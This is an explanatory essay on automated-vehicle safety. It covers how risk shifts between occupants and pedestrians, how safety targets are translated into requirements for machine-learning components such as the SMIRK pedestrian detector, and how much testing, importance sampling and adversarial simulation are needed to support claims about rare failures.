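Suppose that 60 occupants and 40 pedestrians die on a city's roads each year before automated cars arrive, and 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians die each year afterwards. Total deaths fall by 20%, from 100 to 80, so the cars have a positive risk balance. But pedestrian deaths rise by 25%. Unlike the occupants, who benefit from the cars, the pedestrians did not choose to use them.

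Now suppose a second design would reduce occupant deaths from 60 to 40 and leave pedestrian deaths at 40. The total is again 80, so a developer who looks only at totals has no reason to prefer either design. But ten more pedestrians would die each year under the first design than under the second.

Koopman and Widen object to this kind of accounting. Nolte and colleagues report that Koopman and Widen reviewed automotive safety standards and other documents and argued that safety involves more than "net (physical or monetary) harm". They gave examples of safety problems that the usual technical definitions leave out, then proposed a definition of risk that accounts for how much a loss matters to the people concerned. Losses can include wider harm to society and the injury or death of animals.

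Nolte and colleagues agree that physical harm is too narrow a basis but think the new definition adds little, because risk researchers already define risk broadly enough to cover such concerns. They would extend harm to include violations of what people value, such as health, mobility and respect for the law, and then weigh those values against each other. Under either definition, shifting risk onto pedestrians can count against a car even when total risk falls. But neither definition settles how many pedestrian deaths, if any, would be acceptable in exchange for a given reduction in occupant deaths.

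UN drafters have had a similar dispute. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours that a car may encounter. Some delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to discuss the proposal further.

Someone who favours totals can object that giving pedestrians a veto could increase total deaths. If regulators ban the first design and no second design exists, 10 fewer pedestrians die each year but 30 more occupants do. Most people are pedestrians on some days and occupants on others, so many of them would be safer overall if the design were allowed. This isn't true of people who never travel by car, including many children and people too poor to pay for a ride.

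Another argument for using totals is that if regulators divide road users into enough groups, some will appear worse off by chance. If a group's expected deaths fall from four a year to 3.2, it will still record more deaths after the change than before in roughly three out of ten one-year comparisons. If a rise in any group's yearly deaths were enough to block a car, regulators would block many cars that made everyone safer. They could avoid this by naming a few groups in advance, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and acting only on increases too large to attribute to chance.

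The UK government tries to protect such groups, and explains that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which would rule out the first design. But its draft principle is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and a manufacturer could argue that ten more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 30 fewer occupant deaths. The EU and UN definition of unreasonable risk seems to protect such groups even less, because it refers to the overall level of risk for occupants and other road users together.

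The available figures from Waymo don't show a transfer of this kind. The UK government cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. The government cautions that these results come from one operator outside the UK. They also cover only injury crashes in particular cities, so another company's cars, or the same cars elsewhere, could distribute risk differently.

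### Lives lost by waiting

A strict criterion can also lead to more deaths if it delays a system that is already better than the drivers it would replace. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, modelled the lives lost by waiting for nearly perfect vehicles. The UK government makes a similar argument against demanding more than careful and competent driving. It expects a higher standard to delay deployment and its safety benefits, but does not estimate how many lives would be lost.

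Suppose the developers in the taxi example could release the taxis now, at 18 deaths a year compared with 40 for average drivers, or wait two years for a version that causes only 9. Releasing now would prevent 22 deaths in each of the two years, or 44 in all, and would cause no extra deaths later if they upgrade the whole fleet when the better version is ready. If real driving also supplies data that help them improve the taxis, waiting could delay the better version too.

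The advantage of releasing early can disappear if the early taxis cannot be upgraded, because they would then cause nine more deaths a year than the later version. After nearly five years, the extra deaths would cancel out the 44 lives saved by releasing early, and from then on waiting would have been the better choice.

A public backlash could also reverse the result. Suppose a series of crashes involving the early taxis led the city to ban all driverless taxis for the ten years after the better version was ready. That version would have prevented 31 deaths a year, so the ban would lead to 310 more deaths. Over the whole period, waiting then leads to fewer deaths if early release raises the chance of such a ban by more than about 14 percentage points. A crash that a competent driver would easily have avoided might do more to bring about a ban than several that nobody could have prevented,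 even if the total number of deaths were the same. The UK government cites a DG Cities survey suggesting that a standard above careful and competent driving could increase public support considerably. A stricter standard might therefore delay the first taxis but speed up their later adoption.

The calculation also assumes that the taxis replace average drivers. If most of their riders would otherwise have taken a train, or driven carefully and sober, early release saves far fewer lives. Careful and competent drivers cause 20 deaths a year in the example, and the first version would prevent only two of them. Releasing it two years early would then save four lives, and waiting would be better if early release raised the chance of the ten-year ban by about four percentage points or more.

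## How does a safety target become a threshold for a learned component?

A limit such as 10 deaths per 100 million hours applies to a whole vehicle, so the engineers who train its pedestrian detector can't test the detector against it. They need to know how many pedestrians the detector may miss. Safety engineers therefore divide the tolerated risk among the possible causes of harm and work out how often each component can fail without exceeding its share.

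Suppose they allow missed pedestrians to cause at most one serious collision per 100 million km (the numbers are again invented). About once every 10,000 km the car gets into a conflict, meaning that it will hit a pedestrian unless something prevents it. That makes 10,000 conflicts in 100 million km. If the detector misses the pedestrian, other safeguards may still prevent the collision. A separate radar system may apply the brakes, for example, or the pedestrian may jump back. So:

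serious collisions = conflicts × detector's miss rate × share of misses that the other safeguards fail to stop

If the other safeguards stop 99.9% of misses, the detector may miss 10% of pedestrians in conflicts, because 10,000 × 10% × 0.1% = 1. If they stop only 99%, it may miss 1%. Lowering the estimate for the other safeguards by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the requirement on the detector ten times as strict. Moving the car to a city where conflicts happen every 1,000 km has the same effect.

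### When safeguards fail together

The 99.9% has to be the share of the detector's misses that the other safeguards catch. Tests of the safeguards alone instead measure how often they work across all conflicts. The two figures are equal if the safeguards fail independently of the detector, but they may not, because rain, darkness and dirt can affect several sensors at once.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 conflicts happen in heavy rain. The detector misses 1,000 pedestrians, 600 of them in the rain. The other safeguards would fail in 10 of the 10,000 conflicts, all in the rain, so their failure rate there is 1%. They fail to protect about 6 of the 600 pedestrians the detector misses in the rain. The detector has met its 10% limit and the safeguards have met their 99.9% requirement, yet the car causes about six serious collisions instead of one. If the safeguards failed only on pedestrians the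 detector had also missed, the car would cause ten.

Engineers can avoid this mistake by testing the safeguards on the detector's actual misses, or by setting a limit for each condition. In the example, the limit for rain would be 100 misses among the 1,000 pedestrians, or 10%, but the detector misses 60%.

The same care applies when the safeguard is a person. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) accept that backup from human oversight or from components that don't use machine learning can justify a less demanding requirement on the learned component. But they want engineers to account for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output. A clinician who knows that the software found nothing on a scan may look less carefully, and so catch fewer of the software's misses than a test of clinicians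 working alone would suggest.

### Choosing the operating point

A detector usually produces a score, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. If the engineers can put a cost on each kind of error, they can calculate where to stop. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and not braking has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The car should brake when the second is larger, which means when:

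*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed hazard does 999 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the threshold for braking is a 0.1% probability of a hazard. In 1,000 cases with exactly that probability, one hazard is real on average. Braking every time causes 999 needless stops and never braking causes one miss, so both policies do 999 units of harm.

Needless braking can also injure people. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, point out that a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, and that other drivers may overtake it suddenly and dangerously. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, rated both errors for SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake that assists a human driver. They considered a missed pedestrian more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case. Needless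 braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. If a false alarm is given a weight of 50 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 4.8%.

The car also has gentler options than an emergency stop. The National Academies give the example of a vision system that can't identify an object 100 m ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. Slowing slightly when there is no hazard does very little harm, so it can be worthwhile even when the probability of a hazard is far too low to justify hard braking.

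This rule finds the least harmful balance between misses and false alarms for a given detector, but the detector may still miss more pedestrians than the safety target allows. Engineers could lower the threshold further, but by their own estimates, the extra false alarms would do more harm than the extra detections would prevent. It would be better to improve the detector or the other safeguards, or to narrow the domain.

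The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If a model is calibrated, about one in 1,000 of the possible hazards to which it assigns a probability of 0.1% is real. If one in 100 is real, the expected harm from failing to brake for them is ten times that from braking. Developers can make the probabilities inaccurate by adding rare cases to the training data. If the ratio of pedestrians to empty road is ten times as high there as in real traffic, the model may assign a probability of 1% when the true probability is about 0.1%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real frequency.

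### From missed stop signs to model requirements

AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues' method, divides the work on a learned component into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and add a part to the safety case. They often have to return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more data after a failed test. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025) applies it to a camera system that detects traffic signs. Paterson and colleagues use nearly the same example for AMLAS, so readers can follow the two together.

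In the scoping stage, engineers decide what the component must do, whatever technology it uses. They start with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing by the number of signs it will pass gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so the engineers then work out how many detections the decision software needs. They also calculate how far away the car must see the sign to stop comfortably, assuming its highest speed and worst braking. The result is three requirements:

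- The detector finds a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports one in less than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement uses Paterson and colleagues' wording. Hawkins's version forbids detecting an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame", which could be read as allowing false alarms in almost every frame.

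Neither example gives the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles, so readers can't check whether detecting a sign in 95% of frames is enough, and it might not be. Suppose a car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one, or 0.5%. At 30 mph it covers the last 80 metres before a sign in about six seconds, or 60 frames at ten frames a second. A detector that misses 5% of frames at random will see every sign many times. But a detector that finds 95% of signs in every frame and the other 5% in none, perhaps because branches hide them, also has 95% recall per frame. It misses ten signs per 1,000 miles, ten times the limit.

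False alarms raise the same problem. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the car can't brake after just one detection. If it waits for three in a row, and errors in successive frames are independent, the chance of false alarms in all three of any given successive frames is one in a million. But an advertisement that looks like a stop sign may cause a false alarm in all three, and waiting also delays the response to real signs.

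In the requirements stage, developers translate these requirements into measures that suit a model. Both examples use mean average precision (mAP), which combines recall, precision and how well the boxes the model draws around objects match the true ones. It measures that match with intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The model must reach an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

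Using a single mAP value to represent three safety requirements is a weak step in the argument. Paterson and colleagues do this even though they write that a single value can rarely define safe performance. Good precision can make up for poor recall in the average. mAP also summarises results across many thresholds, so engineers can't use it to determine which threshold to use in the car. Hawkins therefore asks developers to show that a model with an mAP of 0.90 meets all three requirements, for instance by calculating distances in metres from the camera images.

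The model must also maintain its mAP across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. With three or four levels each, these six features have 1,728 combinations.

### Data, learning, verification and deployment

For the data stage, AMLAS says that data should be relevant to the system's operating conditions, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete, meaning that they cover the conditions in which the model must work. Hawkins shows how developers might compromise on each property. The car is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use. The images also come from a different camera model than the car's, though its performance is similar. There are too few images of warning signs for particular animals, so the developers balance the classes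 by merging these signs into one class, without adding images.

Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. The developers want images of every viable combination of conditions. The original data contain 43 classes of signs and there are 1,728 combinations, so even one image of each sign in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than they have. Some combinations can't occur, but others need many more than one image. The developers find too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic examples. They use generative AI for rain and glare, and simple mathematical models for fog.

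In the learning stage, they start from a network that a truck already uses, which saves training time. They train many candidates, discard those that fail the requirements on internal test data, and choose the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms from the rest. Hawkins wants them to record the reasons for this choice, including what happens if the car misses a sign in a single frame or reports one that isn't there.

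For verification, people who did not develop the model build a separate test set. They include difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. They also add increasing amounts of artificial haze until the model fails. The chosen model keeps its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. It is meant to do at least as well in fog as a competent human driver, so the developers still have to find out what density of real fog corresponds to 0.5 and how well people see stop signs in it.

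In deployment, the last stage, developers install the model in the complete system and test whether the system meets its safety requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle if a model meets its requirements only in some conditions. Those engineers can then strengthen other safeguards or narrow the domain to exclude the other conditions.

The AMLAS safety case for a component explicitly assumes that the vehicle's engineers have set the right requirements. If they wrongly believe that other safeguards stop 99.9% of misses from causing harm, the car can be too dangerous even when the case for a detector that misses 10% is otherwise sound.

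### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues published SMIRK and a complete AMLAS safety case for its pedestrian detector. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then uses an anomaly detector to look for signs that the network's answer is unreliable. This separate model compresses and reconstructs the image around the object. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so the car doesn't brake.

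The researchers kept the domain very small so that they could complete the safety case. The car drives on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h and without other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

SMIRK's developers adapted their main limits from earlier research, including an example in the AMLAS guidance, and checked that the system could meet them. They did not derive these limits from a tolerated number of collisions. The table shows the results on the images they had reserved for independent verification.

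| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but this depends on which limit applies in the last row. Their written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss, but they allow 3% when reporting the results. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

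The percentages in the first row understate recall because the researchers divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. In the images that do show a pedestrian, SMIRK found 98.0% of pedestrians within 80 m with the anomaly detector and 99.9% without it.

The researchers set the network's confidence threshold at 0.448 to keep false positives within their limit on validation data. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, this threshold would make sense only if a miss were about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. On the verification images, the network still produced too many false positives, so SMIRK relied on the anomaly detector to meet the limit.

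The anomaly detector cut false positives within 80 m from 330 to 23 but raised misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. About half of the original false positives were pyramids, which the researchers had included as objects the system should not brake for. The rest were mostly children whom the network had detected but drawn a badly fitting box around, and braking for them would have been right. The anomaly detector therefore prevented about 165 real mistakes and caused 2,762 new misses.

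That looks like a very bad trade on these images, but 97% of them show a pedestrian, whereas most images from an ordinary drive would not. The high share of pedestrian images also makes the false-positive rate look low. The network alone mistook a pyramid for a person in nearly 3% of the images within 80 m that had no pedestrian. To decide whether the anomaly detector reduces harm, the researchers would need to know how often a real car encounters pedestrians and misleading objects.

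SMIRK also had to recognise pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance, but these requirements had no numerical limits of their own. Borg and colleagues instead reported results for groups such as men, women, children, runners and partly visible people. The anomaly detector raised the miss rate from 0.08% to 3.8% for men, but only from 0.11% to 0.13% for women. The only man in the verification images was a construction worker. The researchers had trained the system on two men and a woman in casual and business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably flagged his clothes as unusual. Construction workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a road. The overall limit of 7% did not reveal this problem, just as an average can conceal poor performance in one scenario.

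SMIRK missed the person in 22% of images where someone was only partly inside the picture, three times the general limit. Borg and colleagues list this as a known weakness. SMIRK did better on children than it did overall, with a recall of 99.4% within 80 m, but it missed many children further away.

The researchers also tested the complete system in 25 simulated conflicts, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely slowed the car before the impact. Perfect detection would not have prevented this collision, so the calculation for the whole vehicle has to include collisions that happen despite prompt braking, as well as missed detections. SMIRK never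 braked in the 13 scenarios with other objects, but the objects were simple shapes, and the simulation contained only what the researchers had put there. Borg and colleagues warn that this particularly limits what can be learned from the tests about false alarms.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Standard detection scores treat a missed car parked 50 metres away in the next lane like a missed car 10 metres straight ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. If *v* is the speed at which the car approaches an object moving at constant speed, *R* the distance between them and *t* the reaction time, the required deceleration is:

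*a* = *v*² / (2 × (*R* − *v* × *t*))

Kaul and colleagues score each missed object by the highest deceleration it would have required at any moment. A car travelling at 8 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs gentle braking of 0.7 m/s² to stop for a stationary object 50 metres ahead, but 4.2 m/s² if the object is 10 metres ahead. For a false detection, they multiply the average deceleration by the time the error lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. In one recording, a tracker reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking needed at any moment was moderate, but the total speed loss was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. A third metric measures how sharply the car would have to swerve.

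On two public driving data sets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. Developers can use such scores to decide which errors to examine first, but Kaul and colleagues say the scores can't replace tests in which the car reacts to what it detects. In another recording, a detector missed a real vehicle ahead for about 16 seconds, and the required braking never exceeded 2.4 m/s². But the car that made the recording was slowing down at the time. A car that relied on the faulty detector might have kept its speed and needed to brake much harder.

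Other metrics build more of the judgement into the score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines an object's speed, direction, distance and size with the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection, since errors in finding lanes and objects can interact. A single score makes detectors easy to compare, but its weights determine how many minor errors count as much as one grave error. Two reasonable sets of weights could rank the same detectors differently.

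A detection metric can be tested by seeing whether cars crash less when their detectors score better on it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) does this in simulations where the car reacts to its detections, using a metric that measures whether the predicted box fully covers the object as seen from the car. A box that is slightly too large may make the car keep a little more distance, while one that is too small may let it clip the part of the object outside the box, yet an ordinary overlap score could rate the two equally. Simulated collision rates are better evidence for a metric than a plausible formula, but they depend on how the simulated car plans its route and how realistic the traffic is.

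### From the test set to the road

A detector's measured miss rate depends on which cases the testers include. Suppose it misses 5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 40% in fog. If 2% of the test cases are foggy, its miss rate is 5.7%, which meets the 10% limit from the first example. If 20% are foggy, its miss rate is 12%, and it fails. Engineers can correct for the share of fog by reweighting, as with the extra floods in the second section, but not for conditions they never tested.

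Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, argue that these problems leave little confidence in test scores as evidence for a safety case. They borrow a principle from software testing, that a good test is one likely to reveal a defect. They look for missing combinations of conditions, add noise to images, and search for patterns of activity inside the network that the existing tests don't produce. They keep new test cases if the model does worse on them. Measured performance fell when they tried this on a stop-sign recogniser and on a system that finds railway tracks in images.

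The fall in the score shows that the original tests missed weaknesses. The method deliberately selects cases that lower the score, so the new score doesn't measure how often the systems would fail in use, and developers would be wrong to compare it with a limit meant for a representative test set.

Sahu and Carlan expect many possible inputs to remain untested even then. They recommend a monitor that blocks the model's output when an input looks unfamiliar, and suggest measuring the remaining risk by the failures it doesn't catch. That measure would leave out any harm caused by blocking correct outputs. In SMIRK, the monitor is an anomaly detector, and it caused more than nine in ten of the misses within 50 metres.

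## How much testing does a claim about rare harm need?

A car that crosses 20 flooded roads without a failure may still fail on one flood in ten, because a car with that failure rate has a 12% chance of crossing 20 in a row. Before developers can claim that a failure rate is below some limit, they need to run enough tests that a car above the limit would be unlikely to pass them all.

If the car fails in a share *p* of encounters and the encounters are independent, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

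(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e* raised to the power −*np*, and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. So *np* is about 3, and:

upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

A car that fails in 1% of encounters passes a test of 300 encounters about 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that 95% of the cars that pass fail less often. If nine out of ten designs fail in 1% of encounters and the tenth never fails, about three in ten of the designs that pass will have the 1% failure rate.

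*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 3,000, roughly the size of Waymo's, would need five months.

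But 275 million miles is the minimum, for a fleet that kills nobody. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. Other claims take much longer:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
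| Failure rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the second row are much larger than those in the first because an estimate within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. The third row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is better at all when it really is 20% better. If it is only 5% better, the figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles.

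Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic. In their calculations, they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. They conclude that developers can't use test driving alone to show, before release, that their cars cause few enough deaths.

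### A claim about one scenario

Suppose a car meets a flooded road once in 100,000 miles. Testers would need about 300 encounters, or 30 million miles of ordinary driving, to show that it fails on fewer than 1% of floods. The hundred-car fleet would need about 16 months to drive that far, and nearly all of those miles would be on dry roads, which provide no evidence about floods.

Developers can use the same 30 million miles to test other scenarios that are at least as common. However, each added test is another chance to pass by luck. If a car just misses the 1% limit in each of 20 scenarios, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one test. To keep that chance at 5%, developers need about 600 encounters per scenario instead of 300.

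A test that allows no failures also rejects many good cars. A car that fails on 0.5% of floods, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 floods without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail on no more than about 0.035% of floods. Developers can allow one failure if they extend the test to about 470 floods, or two if they extend it to about 630.

Developers have to choose the number of floods in advance. If they plan for 300 but extend the test to 470 after one failure, a car at the 1% limit gets a second chance to pass, so its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to more than 7%. Betschinske and colleagues note that sequential tests avoid this problem because they have a rule for whether to accept, reject or continue after every failure. But these tests rarely shorten the distance a failure-free car has to drive. At 99% confidence, they do so only if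 developers accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a car that is good enough.

The easiest way to reduce the mileage is to demand less confidence. An example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 1.1. Showing that a car fails on fewer than 1% of floods then takes about 110 encounters without a failure, but a car that fails on 1% of them would pass that test one time in three. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard sets no minimum confidence level.

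### What a software update does to old evidence

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate is the same across all *n* encounters, but an update to the system can change that rate. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour considerably, so results from the old version may not represent the new one.

The hundred-car fleet meets about 220 floods a year. If the company updates the software every six weeks, each version meets about 25, and 25 encounters without a failure give an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate. The company can combine results across versions only if it assumes that no update made the car worse on floods, which is part of what the tests should show.

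Developers often release an update because the system failed. If they remove each failure from the count as fixed but keep all the earlier successes, they can reach 300 "clean" flood encounters for a car that has never handled 300 floods in a row without failing.

To reuse some of the old evidence, engineers commonly replay recorded sensor data through new software. If the new version makes the same decisions as the old one on all 300 recorded floods, the earlier result still applies, provided that nobody used those recordings to develop the update. If its decisions differ, the recording can't show what would have happened next, because the other drivers were reacting to the old version. If engineers change the camera or its position, the recordings no longer match what the new car's camera would capture, so Betschinske and colleagues say that full road testing is still necessary.

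Bayesian statistics lets developers give partial weight to the old version's test results. They start with a belief about the failure rate, based on earlier versions, and revise it as new results arrive. If they decide that the 300 old floods are worth 150 new ones, they need only 150 more. But Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted method for deciding how much weight old results should get, and the starting belief can strongly affect the answer.

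### Seeking out danger and correcting for it

Instead of waiting for floods, testers can stage or simulate them. They then see far more failures than ordinary driving would produce, so they can't report the raw failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of conditions *x* in ordinary operation and *q*(*x*) their probability in the tests. With *fail*(*x*) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and summing over all *n* tests:

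estimated failure rate = (1 / *n*) × Σ *fail*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

If the testers make a condition 500 times as common in tests as on the road, they count each failure in it as 1/500 of a failure. The two effects cancel, so the estimate is correct on average, as long as every condition in which the car could fail has some chance of being tested.

An estimate that is correct on average is not enough. Suppose a car always fails in a condition that makes up 0.5% of encounters, but the testers think the condition is harmless and include it in only 0.005% of tests. In 95% of test programmes with 1,000 tests, the condition never appears, so the estimate leaves it out. In nearly all the others, it appears once, with a weight of 100, and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimates average to the correct 0.5% over many programmes, but no single programme comes close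 to it.

A defensive mixture reduces this danger by keeping part of the budget on ordinary conditions. If *g*(*x*) is a distribution concentrated on dangerous cases and *α* is the share of tests drawn from it:

*q*(*x*) = *α* × *g*(*x*) + (1 − *α*) × *P*(*x*)

Each weight is then at most 1 / (1 − *α*). If *α* is one half, the neglected condition appears in at least 0.25% of tests, so 1,000 tests have a 92% chance of including it.

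Suppose we give half of 1,000 tests to a scenario with a natural frequency of 0.1%, such as the flooded roads in the first section. The other half follow ordinary conditions and include 0.5 floods on average. If the car fails in 25 of the roughly 500 flood tests, those failures make up 2.5% of all tests. But the tests made floods about 500 times as common as they are in the real world, so each failure has a weight of about 0.002. The 25 failures therefore add 25 × 0.002 / 1,000, or about 0.005%, to the real-world failure rate. This equals the failure rate on floods, 5%, multiplied by their frequency, 0.1%.

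Ordinary conditions have a weight of 2 in this example, because they receive only half the tests. A single failure on a dry road would therefore add 0.2% to the estimated overall failure rate, 40 times as much as all 25 failures on floods. Even if no dry-road test fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the failure rate there. The testers would have needed 500,000 ordinary encounters to see as many floods. They have learned a lot about floods but still know little about the overall failure rate.

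At the severities used in the first section, the 0.005% from floods causes as much harm as a 0.5% failure rate on ordinary roads.

Testers also have to find the dangerous conditions before they can test them more often. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, note that choosing a good test distribution generally requires the knowledge that the tests are supposed to supply. One solution is to gain that knowledge in stages. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that uses a statistical model to predict where safe conditions turn into unsafe ones. Testers use the predictions to choose new tests near that boundary, and each result improves the model. They then sample the dangerous region heavily, as part of a defensive mixture, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, such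 as 99.9%. In simulated tests of a car's cruise control and of a drone, this method gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing.

### Wrong frequencies and wrong simulators

DNV stresses that such a bound depends on the assumed operating conditions and on how well the simulator or test set-up represents the real system.

If floods make up 1% of encounters rather than 0.1%, the 25 failures add 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate, ten times the original estimate. The measured failure rate on floods is still 5%, so the testers can correct the total without running new tests. Wrong frequencies within the scenario are harder to correct. If most of the tested floods were shallow and most real ones are deep, the 5% is wrong too, and the testers can correct it only if they recorded the depth and tested enough deep floods. A condition that nobody included in *P* gets no tests from the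 ordinary half of the mixture either, so a defensive mixture misses it, as do the coverage metrics in the second section.

An inaccurate simulator gives wrong test results, and no weighting can correct them. If simulated water is easier to see than real water, the car might fail on 5% of simulated floods but 20% of real ones. Floods would then contribute 0.02% to the true failure rate, and running a million more simulations would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Running some real tests can reveal a large error. In 50 staged floods, testers would expect two or three failures if the simulator were right and about ten if the true rate were 20%.

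Staged tests have their own weaknesses. Betschinske and colleagues say that test tracks are much simpler than real roads, and that it is hard to coordinate several vehicles precisely enough to repeat a complicated scenario.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

Many crashes depend on what several drivers do over a few seconds, which makes them harder to name than floods. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used a neural network to find sequences of actions that lead to crashes. Liu and Feng, who wrote the commentary on the curse of rarity, both worked on this study.

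They began with simulated traffic based on recorded human driving. At selected moments, the network raises the probability that one vehicle near the car under test makes a dangerous move, such as a sudden lane change. All other vehicles drive normally. The program records how much it changed each probability and uses this to weight any crash that follows.

The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. The method is called "dense" because it leaves out moments when a crash could not happen soon. In a preliminary experiment whose only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

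Safety testing aims for an accurate estimate of the crash rate, so the training penalises crashes that carry large weights. Feng and colleagues also tried a version that kept collecting training data from the traffic it was learning to produce. It caused more and more crashes during training, but in testing it underestimated the car's crash rate. A test programme that finds more failures is therefore not necessarily better at measuring how often they occur.

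In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in 310 runs in the trained traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the researchers needed 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. This saving is smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes in trained traffic have varying weights, so about 290 of them are needed to match the precision of 30 ordinary crashes.

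For 25 km trips, the number of runs fell from 1.7 million to about 1,800. Without retraining, the trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If that holds for successive versions of the same software, a company could repeat the whole test after every update.

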